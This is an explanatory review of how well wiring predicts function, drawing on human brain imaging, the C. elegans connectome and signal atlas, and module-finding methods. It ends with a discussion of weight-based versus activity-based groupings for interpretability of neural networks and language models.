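A network of 1,000 units has an effective rank of 1 with 1,000 patterns of strength 1, and 0.1 with 100 patterns of strength √10. The variance of the weights is the same in both cases. According to the theory, the fluctuations in a typical unit's activity depend only on that variance, so they are the same in both networks. The number of strong patterns of joint activity also depends on the effective rank, so it differs between them.

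Clark and colleagues found such structure in a map of 18,028 neurons from a fruit fly's brain, where fewer patterns dominated the connections than in a random matrix of the same size. Its influence on joint activity appears only in the covariances between neurons, so recording neurons one at a time would not reveal it.

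## How closely does function follow wiring in the human brain?

Brain regions with strong physical connections between them tend to be active together, but many regions are active together without a direct connection. In people resting in a scanner, wiring accounts for roughly 10% to 70% of the variation in how strongly the activity of pairs of regions is correlated, depending on how finely researchers divide the brain and which pairs they count. The match is closer in areas that handle vision and movement than in areas that combine many kinds of information. *Linking Structure and Function in Macroscale Brain Networks* (Suárez, Markello and colleagues, 2020), a review, describes the link as "imperfect".

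Most of this research compares the connection between each pair of brain regions with the correlation between their activity. Fewer studies compare groups of regions, and those that do rarely measure how closely one partition matches another.

### Measuring the two networks

*Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution* (Betzel, 2020) separates structural, functional and effective connectivity. The contrast between functional and effective connectivity goes back to a 1994 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

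Structural connectivity is the brain's physical wiring. In living people, researchers estimate it with diffusion MRI, which measures the direction water moves in each part of the brain. Water moves more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it, so software can follow these directions from point to point and reconstruct the likely paths of the bundles. This procedure, called tractography, counts the reconstructed fibres between each pair of regions but doesn't show which way signals travel. Tract tracing does show the direction, but researchers cannot use it in living people. They inject an animal's brain with a substance that nerve fibres carry along their length, then examine the tissue to see where it went.

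Researchers almost always measure functional connectivity as the correlation between the activities of two regions. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with nearby neural activity, and images the brain about every two seconds. The smallest volume it distinguishes contains about a million neurons. In most of the studies below, participants had no task, so the correlations come from spontaneous activity.

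Effective connectivity is the influence of one region on another. To estimate it, researchers must either intervene, for instance by stimulating a region through an implanted electrode, or assume a model of how activity spreads, usually one constrained by the known wiring.

Some patients have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Soon afterwards, the correlations between activity in the two halves almost disappear, according to studies cited in *Predicting human resting-state functional connectivity from structural connectivity* (Honey, Sporns and colleagues, 2009). So wiring does cause correlated activity, but it is harder to say how much of the correlation in an intact brain comes from direct connections.

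### Predicting correlations from connections

Honey and colleagues scanned five men with diffusion MRI and, on two days, with fMRI. They divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 998 small regions of about 1.5 square centimetres each, and also averaged these into 66 large ones. They correlated the strength of the connection between two regions with the correlation of their activity. The table gives the results for data averaged over the five men, with the square of r in the last column.

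| Regions | Pairs of regions included | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | All | 0.66 | 44% |
| 66 | Only pairs with a consistent connection | 0.82 | 67% |
| 998 | All | 0.36 | 13% |
| 998 | Only pairs with a consistent connection | 0.53 | 28% |

Neudorf, Kress and Borowsky (2021), in *Structure can predict function in the human brain*, credit this study with showing that direct connections account for about half the variance. That is a fair summary of the results for the 66 large regions but not for the 998 small ones. Averaging over large regions removes noise but also hides mismatches between the small regions inside them.

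Strong connections usually came with strong correlations, but unconnected pairs often had strong correlations too. Honey and colleagues therefore tested whether they could identify connections by picking the pairs with the highest correlations. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the connected pairs also caught more than 40% of the unconnected pairs, which were about 30 times as numerous as the connected ones. Out of 3,100 pairs, 100 of them connected, this threshold would pick 80 connected pairs and at least 1,200 unconnected ones, so only about 6% of the chosen pairs would be real connections.

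Nearby regions are more likely to be connected and also more likely to have correlated activity, so distance could account for some of the link between the two. But after Honey and colleagues removed the effect of distance from the correlations between the 66 regions, connection strength still predicted what was left (r = 0.47), which means distance alone does not explain the relationship.

### Comparing groups of regions

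Betzel, Griffa and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-scale community organization of the human structural connectome*, grouped regions by their wiring and asked whether the groups also showed up in the fMRI correlations. They scanned 40 people and used 501 regions of the right hemisphere. Instead of maximizing the modularity score Q directly, they imagined a walker who moves at random from region to region and prefers strong connections. A good group is one that the walker tends not to leave. The score of a partition after walking for time t is

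R(t) = Σ [(e^(−tL))_ij p_j − p_i p_j], summed over pairs of regions in the same group

Here p_j is region j's share of all connection strength, which is also the long-run probability that the walker is there. L is a form of the normalized Laplacian that Filan used for weight graphs. The first term is the probability that the walker starts in region j and is in region i after time t, and the second is the probability expected by chance. For small t, e^(−tL) is close to I − tL, and with this approximation the score at t = 1 is exactly Q. At t = 0 the best partition puts every region in its own group, and as t grows the groups become fewer and larger. Because t sets the scale, Betzel and colleagues did not have to choose a number of groups. They tried 185 values of t.

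For each value of t, they computed the share of the 40 people in whom each pair of regions fell into the same wiring group, and correlated this share with the pair's fMRI correlation. The match was best, at r = 0.50, when the brain divided into about 25 groups of about 21 regions each. This is higher than the 0.36 that Honey and colleagues found for all pairs of small regions. Two regions can share a group without a direct connection, so groups might capture some of the effect of indirect paths. But the two studies scanned different people, and one covered a single hemisphere, so the difference may have other causes.

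Betzel and colleagues also used the fMRI correlations to compute a modularity score for each wiring group, and compared it with the scores of random groups of regions. Many wiring groups scored far higher than the random ones over a wide range of t. The best matches were in areas for vision, touch and movement. The wiring groups missed the default mode network, a set of widely separated areas in the front, back and sides of the brain whose activity is strongly correlated at rest. Most connections that tractography finds are short, so the wiring groups were generally patches of neighbouring regions.

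The brain's wiring and its activity may divide into groups at different scales. *Multi-scale detection of hierarchical community architecture in structural and functional brain networks* (2017) compared the two in 60 adults. In the wiring, the number of stable groups varied across the brain. The fMRI correlations had a flatter hierarchy with fewer stable groups. This difference alone could lower a score of how well the two groupings agree.

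Mišić, Betzel and colleagues (2016), in *Network-level structure-function relationships in human neocortex*, used a statistical method called partial least squares to match sets of connections with sets of correlations as closely as possible, rather than to group regions. They found several reliable pairings, but the connections and correlations in a pairing generally did not join the same regions. Connections between hubs, regions with many connections, played an unusually large part. Hubs matter for any partition of the wiring because they join the groups. Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex*, found a densely connected core at the back and middle of the cortex, whose regions link the other modules.

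### A closer match in sensory areas

A single correlation for the whole brain can hide large differences between regions. Vázquez-Rodríguez, Suárez and colleagues (2019), in *Gradients of structure–function tethering across neocortex*, fitted a separate model for each of 1,000 regions. Their 40 volunteers match those of Betzel and colleagues in number, sex ratio, average age and scanner, so they are probably the same people. For region i, the model predicts its fMRI correlation with every other region j:

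FC_ij = b₀ + b₁ × distance_ij + b₂ × path length_ij + b₃ × communicability_ij

Distance is the straight line between the two regions, and path length is the smallest number of connections that leads from one to the other. Communicability counts all routes between them, including those that revisit regions. With a matrix A that has a 1 for each connection and a 0 elsewhere, it is

communicability_ij = Σ_n (Aⁿ)_ij / n!

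so a route of two steps counts half as much as a direct connection, and a route of three steps a sixth as much.

The model explained 30% of the variance for the average region, with a range of 4% to 62% across regions. It fitted best in visual and movement areas and worst in the default mode network and other association areas, which combine information from several senses. It did not fit regions with more connections noticeably better or worse. Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues used the fMRI correlations to place the regions on a scale from sensory to association cortex, and the model fitted worse towards the association end (a rank correlation of −0.48). The map of good and bad fits was similar in a second sample of 215 people, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 between the two maps.

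These percentages overstate what the wiring itself explains, because distance was the best single predictor. For 696 of the 1,000 regions, distance alone did better than path length and communicability together. Wiring still contributed something, because the fit became worse when Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues rewired the network at random but kept the connection lengths.

Other kinds of data show a similar pattern. *Spatially heterogeneous structure-function coupling in haemodynamic and electromagnetic brain networks* compared wiring with both fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of electrical activity and does not depend on blood flow. Coupling between wiring and activity varied along the axis from sensory to association cortex, so blood-flow artefacts are unlikely to explain all of this variation. In the MEG data, coupling was stronger at slow and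 intermediate frequencies. *Multiscale and multimodal signatures of structure-function coupling variability across the human neocortex* (Facca, Del Felice and Bertoldo, 2024) reports that coupling also varies more over time in association areas than in sensory ones. Strong coupling also occurs outside sensory cortex. In a study that Neuroscience News describes in *Structural and Functional Alignment in the Brain*, wiring and activity matched best in visual areas and in areas below the cortex involved in memory and emotion.

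Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues discuss a theory that association areas expanded quickly during evolution and so escaped the constraints that tie sensory areas to a fixed sequence of processing. Association areas may also receive signals from so many sources that correlations in their activity are hard to predict from pairwise connections.

### How much do indirect paths add?

The previous section showed that covariance in a linear network adds up paths of every length, so a model that includes indirect paths should predict correlations better than one that uses only direct connections. In the brain, the improvement has been modest.

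Honey and colleagues studied pairs of regions that had no direct connection but at least one two-step path between them. They multiplied the strengths of the two connections on each path and added up the products. These totals correlated with the fMRI correlations at r = 0.29, which is about 8% of the variance. The researchers also simulated 998 populations of neurons connected by the measured wiring. The simulated correlations matched the real ones at r = 0.46 for directly connected pairs and 0.37 for indirectly connected pairs. The simulation was no better than the connection strengths themselves (0.53) for directly connected pairs, but it also made useful predictions for pairs without a direct connection.

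When Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues added two more measures of indirect routes to their model, the average variance explained rose only from 30% to 33%. Many such measures are closely related, so each new one adds little. *Structural optimality and neurogenetic expression mediate functional dynamics in the human brain* predicts the correlations from paths up to a chosen length, and including paths longer than five steps did not improve its predictions.

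The kind of path matters somewhat more. *Comparing models of information transfer in the structural brain network* compared measures based on diffusion, in which signals spread along all routes, with the length of the shortest route. The diffusion measures contributed more to predicting function, but with one standard map of brain regions, all the measures together explained only 8.7% of the variance. Zamani Esfahlani, Faskowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local structure-function relationships in human brain networks across the lifespan*, tested many models and found that most did poorly for the whole brain. The models did better when fitted to one region at a time, but the improvement varied by region.

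Another approach is to remove the indirect effects from the activity data. The partial correlation between two regions is the correlation that remains after subtracting what all the other regions predict about them. Santucci, Jimenez-Marin and colleagues (2025), in *Partial correlation as a tool for mapping functional-structural correspondence*, apply this idea to resting fMRI. In the previous section's chain of three units, where unit 2 connects to units 1 and 3, the ordinary and partial correlations are:

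| Pair | Connected? | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | No | 0.71 | −0.20 |

The partial correlations separate the connected pair from the unconnected one much more clearly, but the value for units 1 and 3 is not zero. Both units drive unit 2, so for a given level of activity in unit 2, more activity in unit 1 implies less in unit 3. The calculation also requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer images than regions. The 20-minute scans of Honey and colleagues contain about 600 images, too few for 998 regions without further assumptions.

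### How much of the gap is measurement error?

Tractography misses some real connections and reports some false ones. For example, tracer studies in monkeys show connections between the middle and the sides of the parietal cortex, but the scans of Honey and colleagues showed them only weakly, probably because the fibres cross a large bundle at right angles. Their simulation, which used the scanned wiring, largely left the sides of the parietal cortex out of the default mode network. Researchers also have to choose how to turn the scans into connection strengths. *Predicting MEG resting-state functional connectivity from microstructural information* found that different choices gave very different estimates of the wiring and of its relationship to activity.

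Better scans of the wiring would not remove the whole gap. In the simulation, Honey and colleagues knew the wiring exactly, yet its correlation with the simulated activity was only 0.32 to 0.44 for individual participants, compared with 0.39 to 0.48 in the real data. Inferring the wiring from the simulated correlations also failed. At the threshold that caught 80% of the connections, only about 28% of the chosen pairs were really connected, compared with 6% in the brain data. Errors in the scans could explain much of the drop from 28% to 6%, but not the 72% of pairs that were wrongly chosen in the simulation. Tracer data from marmosets, which are small monkeys, also show an incomplete match. *Multimodal analysis demonstrating the shaping of functional gradients in the marmoset brain* compared the main patterns of variation in wiring and in activity across the cortex. The two strongest patterns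 matched closely, but the third and fourth matched less well.

fMRI has its own limits. A correlation does not show which region influences the other, and it may come from shared input. The thalamus is one likely source, and the simulation of Honey and colleagues leaves it out. Part of the mismatch between wiring and correlation is therefore real, but would shrink if the wiring data included more of the brain.

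The correlations also change from scan to scan. In individual participants, the fMRI correlations from one day matched those from another day at r = 0.38 to 0.69. If each scan consists of a stable pattern plus independent variation, the stable pattern explains 38% to 69% of the variance in one scan. Wiring hardly changes from day to day, so even a perfect prediction from wiring could explain no more than that. The measured wiring explained 15% to 23%. By this estimate, variation that does not repeat makes up about a third to four fifths of the unexplained variance. The true share is probably nearer the lower end, because the wiring figures cover only connected pairs, whose correlations Honey and colleagues found to be more repeatable. Some of this non-repeating variation may be real changes in brain activity, since even the simulation's correlations changed between one eight-minute stretch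 and the next.

Averaging over people reduces this noise but hides differences between individuals. When Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues fitted their model to each person separately, individual maps of how well the model fit each region correlated with the group's map at only 0.33 on average, although the correlation was statistically significant in 36 of 40 people. Their method also assumes that each region lies in the same place in everyone. Region boundaries differ between people, especially in association areas, so a region there may mix activity from neighbouring areas. This could make association areas look less closely tied to their wiring than they are and might account for part of the gradient, though the size of the effect is unknown.

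## Do wiring and signalling give the same modules in the worm C. elegans?

Wiring and signalling give mostly different modules in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Researchers grouped the neurons in its head once by their wiring and once by how signals spread between them. Only the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed nearly the same module both times. The two groupings agree more than random ones would, but much less than two groupings of the wiring by different methods agree with each other.

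### A complete wiring diagram and a map of signals

Human imaging compares estimated fibre bundles with correlations between regions of many thousands of neurons or more. In the worm, researchers can compare wiring and signalling between single neurons. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, every neuron can be identified from one animal to the next, and the connections are largely the same. Researchers have traced these connections in electron microscope images. They include chemical synapses, which run in one direction, and gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly.

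The wiring diagram dates from 1986, but a matching map of signals came only in 2023, when Randi, Sharma and colleagues published *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons carry a light-activated protein, a second protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, and coloured markers that identify each neuron. In 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, they used a laser to activate one randomly chosen neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded.

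The head contains 188 neurons, giving 188 × 187 = 35,156 ordered pairs of a stimulated and a responding neuron. Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 of these pairs, about two thirds. They counted a pair as connected if the response stood out from recordings without stimulation at a false discovery rate of 5%. Of the measured pairs, 1,310 (6%) passed. They used a separate test to identify pairs that reliably did not respond, and many pairs passed neither test.

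These connections are a form of effective connectivity and include every route from one neuron to another, so a signal may have passed through several neurons on the way. Pairs connected in this way were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram.

### Signals that the wiring did not predict

Neurons with a direct synapse or gap junction between them were more likely to respond to each other than neurons further apart in the wiring. But many directly wired pairs reliably showed no response, and some pairs with no strong route between them responded strongly.

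Because the measured responses include signals that travel by indirect routes, Randi and colleagues first simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from the number of synapses and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, the fit was poor. R² was below zero, which means the fitted line predicted the responses worse than guessing the average every time. This can happen because the line had to pass through the origin.

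The simulation might have failed because its connection strengths and signs were wrong. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted both to the measured responses, without allowing any connection missing from the wiring diagram. The simulation then matched the responses better, but still poorly. An earlier version of the study, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), explains that the fitting assumed the network was linear and had settled into a steady state. A better method of fitting might therefore have matched the responses more closely with the same wiring.

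Another reason for the mismatch is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing molecules such as neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to any neuron with a suitable receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for most of this release. The mutants had a smaller share of functionally connected pairs, and their responses fitted the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

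The neuron RID shows the effect clearly. Its outgoing connections are few and weak, and the simulation predicted that the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces.

A search for other such cases found 53 pairs that were connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. That is 4% of the 1,310 connected pairs, probably an underestimate because the search misses pairs that communicate both with and without synapses. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped this wireless network separately in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. Randi and colleagues note that the neuron type AVD, which appeared often among their 53 pairs, was also among the 25 best-connected hubs in an early version of that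 map.

The signal map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Synapse counts poorly predicted which neurons were active together. The simulation based on wiring did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best.

### Finding modules in both networks

Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, asked whether the two networks share a broad organization even though their individual connections differ. Both networks covered the same 188 head neurons. They counted two neurons as wired if any of four wiring diagrams, each from a different worm, showed a contact between them. For signalling, they used the significant responses in the atlas. Both networks record whether a connection exists and its direction, but not its strength.

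Dvali and colleagues divided each network with a stochastic block model, in which the probability of a connection from one neuron to another depends on their groups. The method searches for the grouping that best explains the observed connections. The version they used also allows some neurons to have many more connections than others in the same group. It determines the number of groups automatically and combines small groups into larger ones at higher levels. Because the search is partly random, they ran it many times and gave each neuron its most frequent group.

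A block model, unlike modularity maximization, can also group neurons that have similar connections but few links to one another. The method of Watanabe and colleagues groups artificial units in this way.

In the signalling network, two neurons belong in the same module if they influence similar neurons and respond to similar ones. The modules therefore depend on both a neuron's responses and its effects, though these are effects on other neurons, not on the worm's behaviour.

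| | Wiring | Signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Modules | 20 | 6 |
| Neurons in the smallest and largest module | 1 and 20 | 17 and 47 |
| Left-right pairs placed in the same module | 77 of 79 | 53 of 79 |

The number of connections does not explain why the wiring has more modules. Dvali and colleagues raised the threshold for a wired connection until both networks were equally dense, and the wiring still had 16 modules. When they instead lowered the threshold for a signalling connection, the signalling network still had six.

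The last row of the table shows how often the modules keep the left and right versions of a neuron together, counted from the published lists of module members. These twins usually have similar wiring and gene expression, and the wiring modules keep almost all of them together, while the signalling modules separate a third of them. Dvali and colleagues suggest that a signal crosses several neurons, so a difference between left and right anywhere on its route can separate the twins. Measurement noise could also separate them, and they do not test how similar the modules from two halves of the data would be. The signalling modules can't be entirely noise, though, because random modules of the same sizes would keep only about 18% of twins together.

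### What the modules share

The 20 neurons of the pharynx form one wiring module, and 15 of them also make up most of a signalling module, which includes two neurons from elsewhere in the head. The pharyngeal module is much less isolated in the signalling network, where its neurons influence many others, even though the pharynx has only two wired connections to the rest of the nervous system and researchers have long thought that it works largely on its own.

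No other module has as clear a counterpart as the pharynx. Only seven of the 120 possible pairs of a wiring module and a signalling module, including the pharynx pair, shared significantly more neurons than chance would predict.

The signalling modules still make biological sense. The largest, with 47 neurons, contains many of the main sensory neurons for smell and taste and all but one of the interneurons that control crawling. In the wiring, most of these sensory neurons are in two modules and most of the crawling neurons are in a third. Dvali and colleagues suggest that the signalling module may capture a route from sensation to movement. The wiring modules could be useful for finding neurons with similar connections, and the signalling modules for finding neurons that take part in the same reaction.

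In both networks, about 70% of the pairs of modules had denser connections inside each module than between the two. Most of the other pairs had a dense core connected to a sparse periphery. Neurons of the pharynx, the best-matched module, still differed between the networks, as they tended to belong to cores in the signalling network but not in the wiring.

### How low is the agreement?

Dvali and colleagues report an adjusted Rand index of 0.105 between the two partitions, and their published module lists give the same value. In the table, the two rows with a fixed number of modules come from the study, and the other rows are calculated from the lists.

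| Comparison | Adjusted Rand index | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All 188 neurons | 0.105 | 0.30 |
| Without the 20 pharyngeal neurons | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Both networks divided into 6 modules | 0.002 | – |
| Both networks divided into 20 modules | 0.014 | – |
| Random modules of the same sizes | 0 | about 0.1 |
| Highest possible score for modules of these sizes | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The highest possible scores are below 1 because the partitions have different numbers of modules. The scores would reach these maximums if every wiring module fitted entirely inside one signalling module. The index of 0.105 looks better against a maximum of 0.45 than against 1, but it is still low.

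Of the 17,578 pairs of head neurons, 1,059 are in the same wiring module. Of those, 391 (37%) are also in the same signalling module, compared with about 190 (18%) for random modules. Pairs of pharyngeal neurons make up 111 of the 391, and leaving out the pharynx cuts the index almost by half.

The networks' different numbers of modules cannot be the main reason for the low score, because agreement got worse when both were forced to have the same number. But a forced number is not the one that best fits the data, so these two scores may reflect poorly fitting modules as much as the networks themselves.

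### Two algorithms on the same wiring

A low agreement score between wiring and signalling modules is more informative if two groupings of the wiring itself agree better. Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee (2009) provide this baseline in *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system*. They studied 279 neurons from the whole body except the pharynx and weighted each connection by its number of contacts.

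An algorithm like Newman's found six modules with a modularity (Q) of 0.491. Randomly rewired networks averaged 0.258, so the modules reflect more than chance. The Louvain method found three modules with a Q of 0.434. The normalized mutual information between the two sets of modules was 0.496, which Pan and colleagues describe as a substantial overlap.

The result also depends on which connections the analyst includes:

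| Connections included | Modules, counting contacts | Modules, ignoring the number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Gap junctions only | 15 | 11 |
| Synapses only | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 3 |

For wiring alone, 0.5 is a realistic score between two reasonable methods, so a score of 1 is the wrong standard for comparing wiring with signalling. The head neurons without the pharynx score 0.24. The gap between this and 0.496 is larger than it seems, because the chance value is about 0.1 for the 20 and six modules of Dvali and colleagues but only about 0.01 for the six and three modules of Pan and colleagues. The choice of algorithm alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between wiring and signalling.

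The baseline is rough, however, because it covers different neurons, uses the number of contacts, and comes from two modularity methods instead of block models. It also doesn't include the self-agreement check described earlier, which measures how much two runs of the same method differ.

Pan and colleagues also compared their wiring modules with an effect-based grouping. Biologists have identified circuits for behaviours such as egg laying, feeding and exploration by destroying neurons and observing what the worm could no longer do properly. Some of these circuits share neurons, so they are not a partition, and their neurons are spread over several wiring modules. The feeding and exploration circuits have related functions but no neurons in common, and their neurons are distributed over the six modules in similar proportions. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the modules reflect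 function, although they find no one-to-one match between modules and circuits.

### Hub neurons

A network has a rich club if its best-connected nodes have unusually many connections to one another. To find one, Dvali and colleagues took the neurons with more than k connections, for every k, and compared the share of possible connections that existed among them with the share in randomly rewired networks.

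Both networks have a rich club, but the members are mostly different. The wiring rich club has 15 neurons, mostly interneurons. The signalling rich club has 16, spread fairly evenly over sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons. Only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair that helps to drive backward crawling, are in both. Picking 15 and 16 neurons at random from 188 would produce an average overlap of 15 × 16 / 188 = 1.3 neurons, so an overlap of two is close to chance.

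Overall, the number of connections a neuron has in the wiring correlates only weakly with its number in the signalling network (r = 0.22). This may partly be because Randi and colleagues observed some neurons more often than others. The number of observations correlates much more strongly with the number of signalling connections (r = 0.71). Dvali and colleagues reply that the signalling hubs have far more connections than this correlation predicts and that some frequently observed neurons are not hubs. The hubs are therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact of uneven observation, but it could still partly explain the low correlation between the two networks.

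The atlas has other limits. The worms were held still, and they were less active than normal worms even when free to move. The recordings also probably miss many inhibitory signals, since a neuron that is already quiet can't show a drop in activity. Dvali and colleagues ignored connection strengths in both networks, and they suggest that future work test whether including strengths would make the two sets of modules more similar.

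### Predicting activity from the wiring

A companion study from the same Princeton laboratory found the wiring more useful for predicting signalling. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the atlas and used it to predict the rest. Signals in the model could travel only along wired connections, but it still predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection by using indirect routes. Models without this restriction, or with a scrambled wiring diagram, predicted poorly.

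This is hard to reconcile with the poor fit that Randi and colleagues obtained, but the two models differ. Randi and colleagues fitted strengths and signs assuming a linear network in a steady state, whereas Creamer and colleagues wanted their model to capture changing activity, such as when a neuron excites a neighbour that then silences it. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signals may still matter greatly for particular connections, and that differences between animals could lead researchers to underestimate them.

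Accurate prediction from the wiring also does not require matching modules. Suppose neurons 1 to 4 form a row, with connections in both directions between neighbours. Cutting the middle link divides the wiring into {1,2} and {3,4}. Now suppose that the middle link is strong and the outer links are too weak to cause a measurable response. Stimulating the neurons one by one would produce responses only between 2 and 3, which the wiring modules separate. Yet a model with only those three links could reproduce every response once it had learned their strengths from activity. The comparison of modules used only the presence of connections.

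Results from the visual systems of two other animals also support a link between wiring and function. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways using the measured connections between 64 types of cell. The wiring data did not include the properties of individual cells and synapses, so they set these by training the model to detect motion. The model's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The MICrONS project (2025) recorded neurons in the mouse visual cortex and then traced the wiring of the same tissue. Neurons that respond to similar visual features were more likely to connect than the closeness of their fibres alone would predict.

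Neither project tested whether a partition by wiring matches a partition by activity, so their results don't contradict the low scores in the worm. The fly model also needed a task to determine what the wiring did not, and the mouse result is a tendency among pairs of neurons. Both projects concern vision, and in human brains, too, wiring and activity match more closely in visual areas than in association areas. But The Transmitter notes that mice appear to have many silent synapses, which transmit no signal, and that some cells in the fly's visual system respond differently than expected from their connections.

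## Which grouping should an interpretability analysis use?

The best grouping depends on what the analyst wants to know. Grouping by effects is the safest basis for predicting the results of an intervention, and grouping by responses describes what a network represents. Grouping by wiring is useful for a first look when no suitable data exist. All three can fail when applied to single units, because in some networks the separable parts are subspaces that each involve many units.

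Researchers who want a general rule have variously argued for starting from the weights, starting from function, combining the two, or no longer analyzing single units.

### Starting from the weights

The weights are the same for every input, so a description built from them covers inputs that no test set contains. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the AI company Anthropic, compares the hope of understanding a network from its weights to reading a computer program. Activations don't cover all inputs in this way, because groups based on them can change with the choice of inputs.

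Using weights also avoids the need to collect data. *Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, a method that interprets a network's learned features (directions in its activation space) from the weights alone, without a data set or a second model to write explanations. It matches or exceeds existing methods on features whose meaning does not depend on context, but this result does not cover context-dependent features.

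The main objection to grouping units by connectivity is that some of a network's connections play no useful part in what it does. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, if a two-dimensional layer represents three features as evenly spaced unit vectors, 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. A later unit that reads the second feature then also receives −0.5 times the first, even if the two features are unrelated. Researchers call such unwanted connections interference weights.

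*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies some of these connections in a trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This one has one layer and 2.9 million weights, and all its parts communicate through a shared list of 256 numbers. The researchers replaced its feed-forward units with 4,096 learned features, then multiplied out the paths between tokens (pieces of text), positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each measuring the direct effect of one item on another.

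For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the network should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the outputs favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Another example is a feature that is active on line breaks and weakly active on some other blank spaces. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, and its strongest negative ones come from the blank-space tokens. Position hardly affects when the feature is active, because it reaches the feature by two routes whose contributions add up to a roughly constant value. An analyst might wrongly conclude from the weights that the feature tracks position.

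Raw weights are sometimes reliable. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to sensible continuations, and correcting them barely changes the list. But the weights alone don't show which features are like this one and which are like "IN".

One way around the problem is to train networks with less interference. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero. It starts from the hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled sparse one. This approach does not help an analyst explain an existing dense model. It also still requires data, because the method isolates a circuit by replacing the activations of other parts with their averages over the training text.

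### Starting from function

Lange and colleagues assume that structural modularity is useful only as far as it supports distinct functions. They add that distinct functions often have to share information, so a strict division of the wiring could be counterproductive. For example, knowing what an object is makes it easier to locate in a cluttered scene, so a network that does both might need many connections between the units that recognize objects and the units that locate them. Béna and Goodman's experiments support part of this view, because their sub-networks could have quite modular wiring without specializing.

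However, "function" covers both responses and effects, which often group units differently. An experiment by Saha and colleagues shows how much the choice between them can matter. They trained ten recurrent networks of 256 tanh units to report either motion or colour from simultaneous noisy evidence about both, with a signal indicating which to report. For each kind of evidence, they used regression to find the direction in activation space that best predicted its strength.

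These directions explained 77% of the variance in the motion evidence and 76% in the colour evidence, and they were almost perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the same computation also used other dimensions. A description based on responses would therefore have been accurate but a poor guide to the effects of an intervention.

Starting from effects avoids that mistake, but the results depend on the inputs tested. If no path connects a group to an output, the group cannot affect that output on any input, and no finite set of ablations can establish this. Dense networks rarely lack such paths, so this reason to group by connectivity applies mostly to sparse networks.

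### Correcting the weights with activity

A natural compromise is to keep the weights but discount connections between features that are never active together. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that the group at Anthropic had worked on one example at a time mainly to avoid interference weights. They drew attribution graphs, which show how the active features led to one particular output. A description that covers all inputs cannot avoid interference weights this way.

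Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models, used two corrections. Let V_ij be the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and let a_i and a_j be their activations. The expected residual attribution is

ERA_ij = V_ij × average of (a_i if a_j > 0, otherwise 0)

and the target-weighted version is

TWERA_ij = V_ij × average of (a_i a_j) / average of a_j

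The averages run over all tokens in a sample of text. ERA measures how much feature i contributes to feature j per token, counting contributions only on tokens where j is active. TWERA measures the contribution when j is active, giving more weight to tokens where j is strongly active.

Suppose feature i has an activation of 2 on 10% of tokens. Feature j is never active on those tokens. Feature k has an activation of 1 on 5% of tokens, and feature i is active on all of that 5%.

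| Connection | Raw weight | Tokens on which both are active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i to j | 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| i to k | 1 | 5% | 0.1 | 2 |

The connection to j ranks first by raw weight, and both corrections remove it. Such connections are common. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

The one-layer transformer allowed a more careful check, because the researchers could measure what each weight did to the output. They defined a weight's effectiveness as

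½ × average over inputs of Var_p(a)

Here, a lists the changes the weight makes to the output scores, and Var_p is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probability of each output. If a weight raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the effectiveness is zero. The researchers also measured helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when they removed the weight. They treated ERA and TWERA as stand-ins for effectiveness and found the measures quite similar.

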